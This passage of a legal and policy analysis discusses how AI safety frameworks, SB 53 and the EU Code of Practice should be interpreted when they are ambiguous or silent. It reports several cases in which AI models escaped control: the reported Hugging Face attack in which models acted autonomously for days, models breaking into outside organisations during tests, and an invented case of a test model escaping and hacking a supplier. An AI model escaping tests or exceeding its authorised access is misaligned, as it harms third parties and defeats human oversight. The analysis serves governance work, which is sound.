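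The drafting history does little to settle which reading is right, but it shows that the doubt was real. According to the framework's account of the changes in version 2, OpenAI had previously tracked autonomy as part of a broader category and moved long-range autonomy to the research categories because its threat models were not mature enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published within days of version 2, described High cyber capability as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". The commentary was critical of OpenAI, so there was no reason to invent an ambiguity in the company's favour.

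The framework was therefore not silent, but whether it required extra safeguards depended on what OpenAI could show about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is arguable, and someone who puts a lot of weight on the words "Risk-specific" could fairly call the clause ambiguous. But the case for "covered" is stronger, because OpenAI's reading leaves part of the appendix with no effect.

Whether OpenAI complied is a separate question, and the system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks,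 and the simulated network had no defenders to notice an attack and respond.

The definitions make OpenAI's position harder to defend. A model can reach the High level by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, and a model that could do this would also come close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out such automation, so it is hard to see how it could confidently rule out long-range autonomy.

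An evaluator could therefore report that the framework covered the case and that the published evidence does not establish that OpenAI adhered to it. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so the next step is to ask for the record on autonomy. A careful assessment made before large-scale internal use began might show compliance, since the framework does not prohibit proxy tests. If there was no such assessment, a finding of breach would be hard to avoid.

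### Whether authors can settle their own ambiguities

OpenAI published its interpretation of the requirement on the day it released the model. The system card relies on evidence from monitoring the model's use inside the company, so that use had already begun. If the framework required safeguards for internal use, they were probably overdue before the public knew of OpenAI's interpretation.

OpenAI has some claim to explain its own framework. It knows what it meant, and it could lawfully have written the narrower rule from the start, because SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. But outsiders can rely only on what a company publishes. If an unpublished intention could narrow a commitment, the public might learn the real terms only after the company had acted on them. OpenAI could have amended the framework before large-scale internal use and published its reasons. In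 the note, OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions, so it seems to have regarded the note as an explanation of the existing text and not as an amendment.

The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered". That clause does not obviously extend to ambiguity about which safeguards a covered model needs. Even a broader clause would settle the matter only inside the company, because otherwise a developer could give itself the power to decide any dispute with the attorney general.

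The author's explanation is still evidence of what the text means. It deserves more weight if the author gave it before having anything to gain, or if older documents support it. The risk column gives OpenAI's explanation some support, but not enough for it to settle the dispute.

### Reading doubtful terms against the drafter

In contract law, if a term is still unclear after interpretation, a court can apply *contra proferentem* and read it against the party that wrote it. If an insurer's policy excludes "water damage" and it is unclear whether that includes a burst pipe, the insurer may well have to pay, because it could have made the wording clearer and the customer had no say in it. Courts generally use the rule as a last resort, and less readily if both sides negotiated the term.

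These reasons apply well to safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its framework alone, and the people it protects could not ask for clearer wording. A developer that benefits from its own vagueness also has a reason to stay vague. If the two readings of the autonomy clause were evenly balanced, the rule would favour the stricter one, and OpenAI would have been required to implement the safeguards.

However, the state enforces frameworks with penalties, and legal systems commonly take the opposite approach to rules enforced this way. People should be able to find out what a rule forbids before they act, so courts tend to resolve serious doubts in favour of the accused. If a court chose the stricter reading instead, a developer that had followed an honest reading could face a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 for breaching a duty that was unclear when it acted.

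One reply is that the requirement of notice mainly protects people from unclear rules that someone else wrote. The company that wrote a framework is best able to make its rules clear, and can do so at any time. This reply is persuasive when the wording is careless, but less so when the doubt concerns something that nobody understood well when the company wrote the text, as was partly true of long-range autonomy.

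The rule could also lead developers to promise less, because SB 53 sets no required level of safety and a thinner framework is the easiest protection against a strict reading. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that had risk tiers but attached no binding mitigations to them, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. There is no evidence that fear of *contra proferentem* was the motive, but the example shows that a developer can easily keep its detailed promises out of the document that the law enforces.

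As a reasonable compromise, a court could read a doubtful clause against the developer when deciding what the clause requires, but keep the penalty low if the developer had followed a defensible reading and disclosed it. SB 53 leaves some room for this because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. OpenAI would then get some credit for explaining its reading in the system card, but less than if it had done so earlier, since an outside commentary had publicly raised the same doubt ten months before.

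### Official action since February

No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the February dispute. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a disagreement before a company releases its model.

The Hugging Face attack in July changed the argument about autonomy, though it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, not GPT-5.3-Codex. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now". If he is right about the autonomy, OpenAI owed misalignment safeguards for any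 large-scale internal deployment of those models, even on its own reading. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

Johnston also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. He conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind. This doubt matters less because a model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. An evaluator could apply that condition without deciding what "all severity levels" means, but would still have to establish that the attack was novel and the target hardened.

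The attorney general's suit in November concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and no court has yet ruled on them. Neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times report mentions GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53.

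A similar dispute over a new model would probably start from a different document. In February, the Midas Project treated the *Preparedness Framework* as the document SB 53 made binding, and the replies Nolan reported did not contest this. OpenAI has since named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document describes a middle tier of cyber capability in much the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s High level, but attaches no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, and promises "appropriate" mitigations.

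## Whether silence should mean permission or duty

If the evaluator in the invented case concludes that no fair reading of "deploys" covers the test, whether the company breached its framework depends on the default rule. Under a narrow default, a developer may do anything the text does not prohibit. Under a wide default, it must also take precautions that the text's purpose requires, even if no clause mentions them.

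Existing law has elements of both defaults. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety and mostly follows the narrow default. Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a broad duty to mitigate systemic risks, so it is closer to the wide one. Anyone drafting the next statute has to choose between these models, and so does a court if the law does not settle the point.

### Consent and the *Lotus* case

The best-known argument for the narrow default comes from a legal dispute over a shipping accident. In August 1926, the French steamship *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, which sank, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as doing so didn't conflict with international law.

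In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or accepted customs, so nobody should presume restrictions on their independence. It also argued, on practical grounds, that if states always had to cite a universally accepted rule before their courts could act, those courts would often be paralysed, because no such rule exists for many cases.

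Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer that publishes a framework or signs the Code of Practice has accepted the duties in it and should not be presumed to have accepted more. This is most persuasive for documents that a company wrote voluntarily. It is much weaker for law, because companies, unlike states, do not make the law that binds them. California can impose a duty on OpenAI without its agreement, so the fact that a developer never consented to a duty does not show that it is free of that duty.

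The analogy also fails because the *Lotus* rule was reciprocal. France had to accept the prosecution of its officer, but it gained the same freedom to prosecute Turkish officers. The hospital supplier gains nothing from a rule that lets AI developers test dangerous models as they like. It never agreed to bear the risk of those tests, so anyone who argues from consent should count the supplier's lack of consent as well as the developer's.

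The court most associated with the rule "whatever is not prohibited is permitted" did not apply it everywhere. The *Lotus* judgment holds that a state may apply its law at home unless a rule prohibits it, but may not exercise power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A similar division for AI would apply the narrow default to tests whose effects stay on the developer's own servers, and the wide default to tests that could affect other people's systems. The comparison is loose, since a state sends police across a border on purpose, while the company did not intend its model to escape.

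States later reversed the result by treaty. Under conventions of 1952, 1958 and 1982, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state can prosecute after a collision on the high seas (Serdy, 2026). Supporters of the narrow default can argue that people with authority to make rules should fix omissions this way. But the first treaty came 25 years after the judgment. By comparison, 16 months passed between OpenAI writing that its models could not yet pose severe cyber risks and determining that one might have reached the Critical level.

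### What "not prohibited" leaves open

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps* (1979) that the law has no gaps where it is merely silent. If no legal rule prohibits an act, it follows that the act is not legally prohibited, and in that sense the law permits it. Raz thought that gaps arise where the law is indeterminate, for instance because a word is vague, or where two rules conflict and nothing determines which prevails. His use of "gap" therefore covers some of what this reference calls ambiguity.

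Raz's argument seems to favour the narrow default, but it concerns a whole legal system, and a safety framework is only one text. If the framework does not mention testing, then the framework itself does not prohibit the test, but some other law still might. Raz was also describing what follows from the law as it stands, not what a legislature should enact, and if a legislature enacts a wide default, the law is no longer silent.

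Even where no law prohibits an act, the resulting permission is weak. Serdy, who defends the *Lotus* judgment, calls it absurd to treat the absence of a prohibition as a positive right that excuses breaches of other duties. A company free to run a test would still not be free to break into a supplier's network while running it.

The International Court of Justice found only that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the outcome but objected in *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) that this reasoning ignored the differences between conduct that the law tolerates, permits and considers desirable. He also distinguished deliberate neutrality in the law from a court's inability to work out what the law is. An evaluator could use both distinctions by reporting separately whether a framework allows a test, does not cover it, or is too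 unclear for the evaluator to tell.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the same court could not fully settle whether using them was lawful. According to the official summary, the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges found unanimously that international law contains no specific authorisation of these weapons, and by eleven votes to three that it contains no comprehensive prohibition. They then applied the general law of armed conflict and found that using the weapons would usually be unlawful, but they could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph of the opinion stating this, and it passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui.

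Two of the judges drew opposite conclusions from this non-answer. Gilbert Guillaume applied a narrow default. He reasoned that states remain free to act as they think fit when the law gives them no guidance, so the court had implicitly accepted nuclear deterrence as lawful. Bedjaoui refused to apply any default, insisting that the court had only recorded an uncertainty and that nobody should read this as leaving room to call nuclear weapons lawful. Because the court had not stated a default, each judge could claim that his conclusion was consistent with the opinion.

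The vice-president, Stephen Schwebel, thought the court should have declined to give an opinion if it had nothing to say on the most important point. A court can decline to give an advisory opinion, but one hearing the supplier's claim against the developer would normally have to decide who wins, so it needs a default even if it never states one.

### Discretion, notice and predictability

Another judge in the nuclear weapons case, Vladlen Vereshchetin, defended the court's non-answer on grounds that apply well to evaluators. According to the United Nations summary, he thought that a court giving advice, unlike one resolving an actual dispute, must state the law as it finds it and may not fill its gaps or improve it. An evaluator's job is usually closer to giving advice. If evaluators could add whatever duties they thought a framework's purpose required, two of them could reach opposite verdicts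 on the same company, and the company couldn't know in advance which one it would get.

This is a good reason to stop evaluators, but not everyone, from creating duties. A legislature can authorise a regulator to extend a standard, require it to give reasons and let the developer appeal. The narrow default also leaves some discretion, because an evaluator who never goes beyond OpenAI's text still has to decide whether the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

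The argument from fair notice is stronger. A company cannot obey a rule that nobody has stated, so fining it for breaking one is unfair and does little to deter others. But this objection applies to punishing past conduct. A regulator could order the company to disconnect its test machines from the internet from now on, and the company would know about that duty before it had to comply. The objection is also weaker if the company's own staff had warned that a model might escape, because the company could then claim only that it didn't know the law required it to act, not that it didn't know about the danger.

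Supporters of the narrow default also argue that it makes obligations predictable, so that developers can plan, but this depends on how the commitments are written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure what companies have written, not how they behave, and the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. But if a developer owes only what is written in a framework like these, its obligations are predictable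 mainly because it has so few, and the people exposed to the risk can predict very little about what it will do.

The texts also change often. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

### Unforeseen risks and unequal knowledge

The simplest argument for the wide default is that nobody can write a complete standard for a technology that changes this quickly. Anthropic (2026) notes that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, but can now browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. Most frameworks don't provide for such surprises. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

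Even deliberate revisions can go out of date quickly. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Cyber operations had never been a formal risk category, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have since broken into outside organisations during tests. Those incidents were not catastrophes, so Anthropic's judgement may still be right, but the February policy offered little guidance on them.

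The argument is much stronger for risks that a developer knew about, or would have found with reasonable effort, and left out of its framework. If nobody could have foreseen a risk, a duty to guard against it would not have changed what anyone did, so the argument doesn't show that the developer should be held responsible for every omission.

Developers do usually know more than anyone else about their own models. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that companies disclose so little about their testing and governance that verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves and the evaluators they hire. Under a narrow default, a developer can use this advantage against the public by leaving out risks that only it knows about, and nobody outside will notice until something goes wrong.

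But a legal default cannot make a developer disclose information it does not have. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. It cannot show that the risk is high either, even after supporting an extensive laboratory trial.

The narrow default also rewards a company for writing less. If a developer owes only what it has written, each specific commitment adds a way to be found in breach, while leaving one out carries no such risk. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies resist written triggers for similar reasons. A trigger exposes a company's trade-offs and limits its managers' discretion, while ambiguity preserves its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Frameworks could certainly include more. Stelling and colleagues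 calculate that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

Defenders of the narrow default reply that reputation can counteract this incentive, because customers, staff and journalists notice a framework that promises little. They add that a wide default could lead developers to promise even less, if they fear that courts will extend whatever they write beyond what it says.

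### Making the informed party speak

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner examined this kind of incentive in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed party would not want, rather than follow the usual view and choose the term most parties would have wanted. The better-informed party then has a reason to negotiate a different term, and in doing so reveals what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called such a term a penalty default.

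They used the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) as an example. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since the carrier had not known the mill would have to stop. Under this rule, a customer who stands to lose an unusual amount has to say so in advance to be covered, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

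In AI, the developer has the information, so the same reasoning favours the wide default, which developers dislike. A developer could then escape an open-ended duty only by stating what it will do or openly declining to take a certain precaution. The public would learn something from either statement. The option to decline matters to the theory because a duty that nobody can opt out of is a mandatory rule rather than a default.

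One weakness of the analogy is that the carrier can respond to what the miller tells him, but a hospital supplier that reads "we do not isolate our test machines" cannot renegotiate with the developer or opt out of the risk of being hacked. Disclosure protects the supplier only if a regulator, customer or legislature acts on it.

A numerical illustration shows when a wide default would work as Ayres and Gertner's theory suggests. All of the figures are invented. A developer is deciding whether to isolate its test machines, and whether to promise this in its framework. The assumptions are:

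- Isolating the machines costs $4 million.
- A published promise brings in $1 million of extra business, and the developer keeps any promise it makes.
- A finding that the developer failed in its duty costs $20 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost contracts.
- Under the narrow default, a silent developer is never found in breach, and a developer that keeps its promise isn't either.
- Under the wide default, a developer that does nothing has a 30% chance of an adverse finding. Isolating the machines cuts this to 5%, because a court might still decide that the developer should have done more.

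Under the wide default, doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of $6 million (30% of $20 million). Isolating the machines and promising to do so costs $4 million, brings in $1 million in extra business, and leaves an expected cost of $1 million (5% of $20 million), for a net expected cost of $4 million.

Suppose instead that courts treat a specific promise as evidence of a broader one, so that a developer that promised to isolate its machines may be held responsible for every other way a model could escape. The chance of an adverse finding after a promise then rises from 5% to 25%, and everything else stays the same.

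| Expected cost, $ million | Silent, does nothing | Silent, isolates machines | Promises and isolates machines | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow default | 0 | 4 | 3 | Do nothing |
| Wide default, 5% risk after a promise | 6 | 5 | 4 | Promise |
| Wide default, 25% risk after a promise | 6 | 5 | 8 | Isolate the machines without promising |

With these figures, the promise stops being the cheapest choice once the risk after making it exceeds 10%. A wide duty therefore encourages promises if a specific promise largely settles what the developer owes on that subject, but deters them if courts can use the promise to infer further duties.

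In the last row, the developer no longer makes the promise, but it still isolates the machines because doing nothing is riskier. The supplier is better protected than under the narrow default, although nobody outside the company can check. Critics could therefore be right that a wide duty leads developers to put fewer commitments in their frameworks, but wrong to infer that it makes them less careful.

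The size of the sanction also matters. If an adverse finding cost only $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, doing nothing under the wide default would cost an expected $0.3 million, and promising would cost just over $3 million. The developer would do nothing under either default.

### Anthropic's rewrite as evidence

Anthropic, for example, promised less when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it could not provide them. The new policy, Version 3.0, dropped that language and turned some of the most demanding measures, such as security against theft by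 states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the rewrite and added some commitments. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment but became more positive, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

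Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the higher requirements would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements in a way that made them easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

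The best evidence that wide readings discourage promises comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he always saw the first policy as a draft to improve on, and was frustrated that people treated any loosening of it as dishonourable. He says that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy from the start. This is very close to what opponents of the wide default predict.

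He also says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed the old policy's higher thresholds, because declaring that one had could have forced the company to pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, strict consequences can distort what a developer admits about its models as well as what it promises. A wide duty with heavy penalties might have the same effect.

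None of this establishes that fear of broad legal interpretation caused the rewrite. Karnofsky was describing public criticism, not a court or regulator that had read extra duties into the text. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 became law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed monetary penalties for developers that break their framework commitments among the provisions it supported, which would be odd if it feared those penalties.

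SB 53 enforces Anthropic's separate compliance framework, not the voluntary policy that Anthropic weakened. Anthropic had already moved its SB 53 obligations into that framework, so by February the risk of a penalty under the law was a poor reason to weaken the policy.

Competition could explain the rewrite just as well. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic mainly argued that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. The old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, and later versions broadened it. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Separating these causes would require comparing similar developers under different default rules, which is impossible with a single company that gave several reasons at once. The rewrite does show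 that a developer's willingness to promise can depend on how it expects outsiders to treat a later change of mind.

### Positions between permission and duty

This suggests treating punishment and prevention separately, since the arguments for the narrow default are strongest against punishment and those for the wide default are strongest for preventing the next accident. Under a duty to correct, a developer would face no penalty under the standard for the first case that the text did not foresee, but would have to fix the problem and publish what it had changed. In the invented case, a regulator would order the company to isolate its test machines. If another model escaped in the same way a year later, the company could be fined. General law, such as negligence, would govern the supplier's claim for its losses.

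This approach gives developers fair notice of the duty before any penalty applies. But if ignorance of a risk exempts the first case from a penalty, developers have a reason not to investigate their own risks. The exemption should therefore cover only risks that a competent developer would have missed, and only if the developer reported the incident promptly.

If every company gets its own exemption for a first case, ten companies could each have the same accident once without penalty. It makes more sense to end the exemption for everyone when an incident becomes public. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, no frontier developer could plausibly claim that a model breaking out of a test was unforeseeable. This rule depends on reliable public reporting, because a company cannot learn from an incident that another company kept secret.

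Another compromise makes the default depend on what the developer knew. The developer would have to take reasonable precautions against a risk it had identified internally and left out of its framework, but not against one it had no reason to suspect. This follows the logic of *Hadley v Baxendale* and removes the incentive to leave known risks out. However, knowledge would be hard to prove because the evidence is in the developer's own files, and staff may stop writing down their concerns if each memo could create a duty. Requiring developers to keep records of their risk assessments would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

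A legislature could also protect specific promises. If a developer commits to a particular measure for a particular risk and carries it out, the wide duty would require nothing more on that risk until new evidence showed the measure was inadequate. In the numerical illustration, this keeps the risk after a promise near 5%, where promising is the cheapest choice. Developers might promise weak measures to gain the protection, so someone would have to check that the measure seriously addressed the risk.

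A combination of these rules seems better than always treating silence as permission or always treating it as a duty. A developer would face penalties only if it breached a written duty or left out a risk it knew about. A regulator or court, but not an evaluator, could also order it to correct other problems. The hardest case is a risk so severe that the first accident would be the catastrophe, because a corrective order would come too late. For risks on that scale, a developer should by default have to show that a test is safe before running it, even if its framework doesn't mention the test.

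## Filling a gap from purpose and general principles

A regulator or court that decides to fill a gap still has to work out what the developer should do. It can usually start from the standard itself, because a text that overlooks a case still has an objective and some principles for pursuing it. The method has four steps:

1. State the objective, in the standard's own words if possible.
2. Identify the principles that the standard itself recognises, such as proportionality.
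3. Find the least demanding measure that would achieve the objective and respect those principles.
4. Check that the burden is proportionate to the risk, and that the developer could have known what the standard expected of it.

The third step is to find the least demanding measure that achieves the standard's purpose. The new duty rests only on that purpose, so it cannot go further than the purpose requires, though a legislature can choose to require more.

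In the invented case, suppose that "deploys" does not cover the test and that the omission was a gap. The framework's objective is to prevent serious harm from the model's hacking ability, and it matches safeguards to what a model can do. Several measures might serve that objective:

| Measure | Would it have protected the supplier? | Burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing the model | Yes | The company could not find out what the model can do |
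| Put the promised safeguards against misuse in place before testing | Probably not, because they are meant to stop malicious customers and no customer was involved | Months of delay |
| Cut the test machines off from outside networks | Yes, unless the isolation has a flaw | Some tests become less realistic |
| Have staff watch the test | Only if they notice an escape and react in time | Staff time |

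Isolating the machines is the least demanding measure that would probably have helped the supplier. Applying the promised safeguards earlier is the obvious way to fill the gap, but it would probably not have worked.

Proportionality is a separate check, because even the least demanding effective measure can cost far more than the harm it prevents. If the only effective protection were a new $500 million test facility, a court could hardly require it just to protect a single firm's order records. Isolating the test easily passes this check. Fair notice matters only if the regulator wants to penalise the past test as well as require isolation for future ones.

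### The principles in the Code's recitals

The Code of Practice contains most of what this method needs. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, begins with ten recitals that explain the thinking behind the commitments. In the ninth, signatories accept that every commitment and measure "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that purposive interpretation is particularly important because AI develops so quickly.

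Other recitals supply the principles. Under the first of these, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, and it places the state of the art beyond that. A developer therefore can't settle what a gap requires by pointing out that its competitors do nothing either.

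The third recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, especially in how much detail a provider documents and reports. The glossary offers a way to reconcile this with the demand for the state of the art. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" to achieve the purpose, so an unnecessary measure is not appropriate, however advanced it is. On this reading, a provider has to take only the measures that are necessary, but those measures must meet the state of the art.

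The seventh recital adopts the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. It concludes that signatories should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. It does not require them to stop whatever they cannot prove safe.

Under the sixth recital, if a provider can show that a more efficient method achieves equal or better safety, others should recognise the method as an advance in the state of the art and consider adopting it.

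The ninth recital also requires signatories to resolve in good faith any doubts about Appendix 1, which sets out how to identify systemic risks. They must consider how probable and severe the harm is and how the AI Act defines systemic risk. A developer therefore shouldn't use an unclear phrase to exclude a likely and severe risk, and a regulator shouldn't use one to include a trivial risk.

Finally, signatories accept that they must read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. This helps with fair notice, because the office can publish its view of a gap before enforcing that view. The European Commission also promised that during the Code's first year, which ended in August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

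### How much weight a recital has

A recital cannot override an operative provision, which is the part of a text that creates duties. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), German customs demanded that a company repay an EU export refund on cheese because the cheese was for processing. A recital in the preamble stated that the EU calculated refunds for cheese meant for direct consumption, and the German court asked the European Court of Justice whether this excluded the company's cheese. The Court of Justice replied that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions or reading them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The company could keep its refund if its cheese fitted one of the listed product codes.

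A recital can still help decide a case when the wording leaves room for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of its judgments summarises *Kočner v Europol* (2024), in which the press had published a man's intimate messages from phones that Europol, the EU's police agency, had examined for Slovak investigators. A lower court held that he had to prove whether Europol or the Slovak investigators had leaked them. The Court of Justice disagreed, partly because a recital described how hard it is for victims to prove this. He had to show only that unlawful processing during the cooperation had harmed him, and he received €2,000.

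The Code is neither legislation nor an ordinary contract, but contract law leads to much the same rule. Goudie (2017), in *Recitals and interpretation of contracts*, reports a ruling in a lease dispute by the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries. Under that ruling, a recital may help to interpret a term, but if the two are inconsistent, the recital cannot make the term ambiguous. By accepting the ninth recital, the Code's signatories agreed to a way of reading its commitments. Their acceptance may give the Code's recitals more weight than those in legislation, but it does not let a regulator add new commitments.

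Two provisions of the Code show the difference. Signatories must run quick evaluations of a model at "appropriate" trigger points during its development. If a provider retrains its model every week but evaluates it only once a year, the Code's purpose is a good reason to find that the provider's trigger points are not appropriate. By contrast, Commitment 6, on security, exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters are already public. Even if a regulator thinks an exempt model is dangerous enough to need protection, the recitals cannot remove an exemption that the Code states so clearly.

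### A serious risk outside the four specified ones

The Code covers many risks that it does not name, because Measure 2.1 sets out a procedure for finding them. Every signatory must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and must also look for others.

Suppose hundreds of European companies manage their cash with software that runs on one provider's model. The provider discovers in tests that when the model reads a false report that a bank is failing, its many copies withdraw money from that bank at the same moment, which could cause a bank run that no person decided to start. This risk does not fit any of the four risks well, because nobody has built a weapon, hacked a computer or manipulated the public, and the provider can still shut the model down.

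The provider first lists possible risks under the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples that signatories must draw on, including risks to critical sectors and economic security, so a bank run belongs on the list. The provider must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, so the Office can alert providers to a new risk without amending the Code.

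Next, the provider analyses the risk's sources and nature. Two of the possible sources listed in Appendix 1.3 fit: poor coordination between models and a large number of business users. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. A run on a major bank would clearly have a significant impact on the EU market, and the fault could spread at scale from the model to the companies that build on it, and then to their customers. The remaining characteristic, that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities", is harder to establish. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Simple trading programs can also join a rush to sell, so the provider could argue that this risk is not specific to its model.

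The appendix classes a risk's tendency to increase with a model's capabilities as a contributing rather than essential characteristic, so "specific" must mean more than that. But it can't mean that only an advanced model could cause the harm, because the Code treats cyber offence as systemic even though people carried out cyberattacks long before such models existed. The best reading is that advanced capabilities must add substantially to the risk. The experts who chaired the drafting would probably resist a broader reading, because in a statement published with the Code they asked the Commission to declare that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

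To see how the good-faith rule helps, take an invented example in which the chance of a run is 2% a year with the provider's model and 0.1% with ordinary software, and a run would cost €20 billion. The model makes a run 20 times as likely and raises the expected loss from €20 million a year to €400 million. A provider reading the appendix in good faith should identify a risk this probable and severe as systemic.

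Once a provider identifies the risk, it has most of the duties that apply to the four specified risks. It must write scenarios of how a bank run could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define the level of risk it accepts, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risk is within that level. For the four specified risks, it must define the level using tiers based on model capabilities. For other risks, if tiers are unsuitable, it can use different criteria, such as the share of a bank's deposits that leaves within an hour in a simulation. If the risk is too high, it might be enough for the licence to require that a person approve large withdrawals.

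A provider that never looked beyond the four specified risks has not followed Measure 2.1, but one that considered the risk of a bank run and rejected it for defensible reasons has, even if an evaluator disagrees with the conclusion. The provider has to describe how it identified risks in its report to the AI Office, so the office can check which of these happened.

If the harm were certain to stay within one supplier, as the loss of the order records did, it would not be systemic, and interpreting the Code by its purpose would not justify treating it as such. But the escape itself would be strong evidence about two of the specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. If the escape amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider would also have to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

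### Replacing a listed security measure

For security, by contrast, the Code pairs each measure listed in Appendix 4 with an objective, and Measure 6.2 lets a provider replace the measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix lists a policy on removable media, with the objective of reducing the risk from malware and malicious use of portable devices. A provider that has physically disabled the ports on all its machines has met that objective without a policy.

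Other replacements would fail, such as substituting stricter confidentiality agreements for the staff training on insider threats listed in the appendix. The objective of that training is to make people aware of the threats. Stricter agreements might deter leaks, but they would not teach anyone to notice a colleague copying model weights, so the provider would have to add a measure that teaches this.

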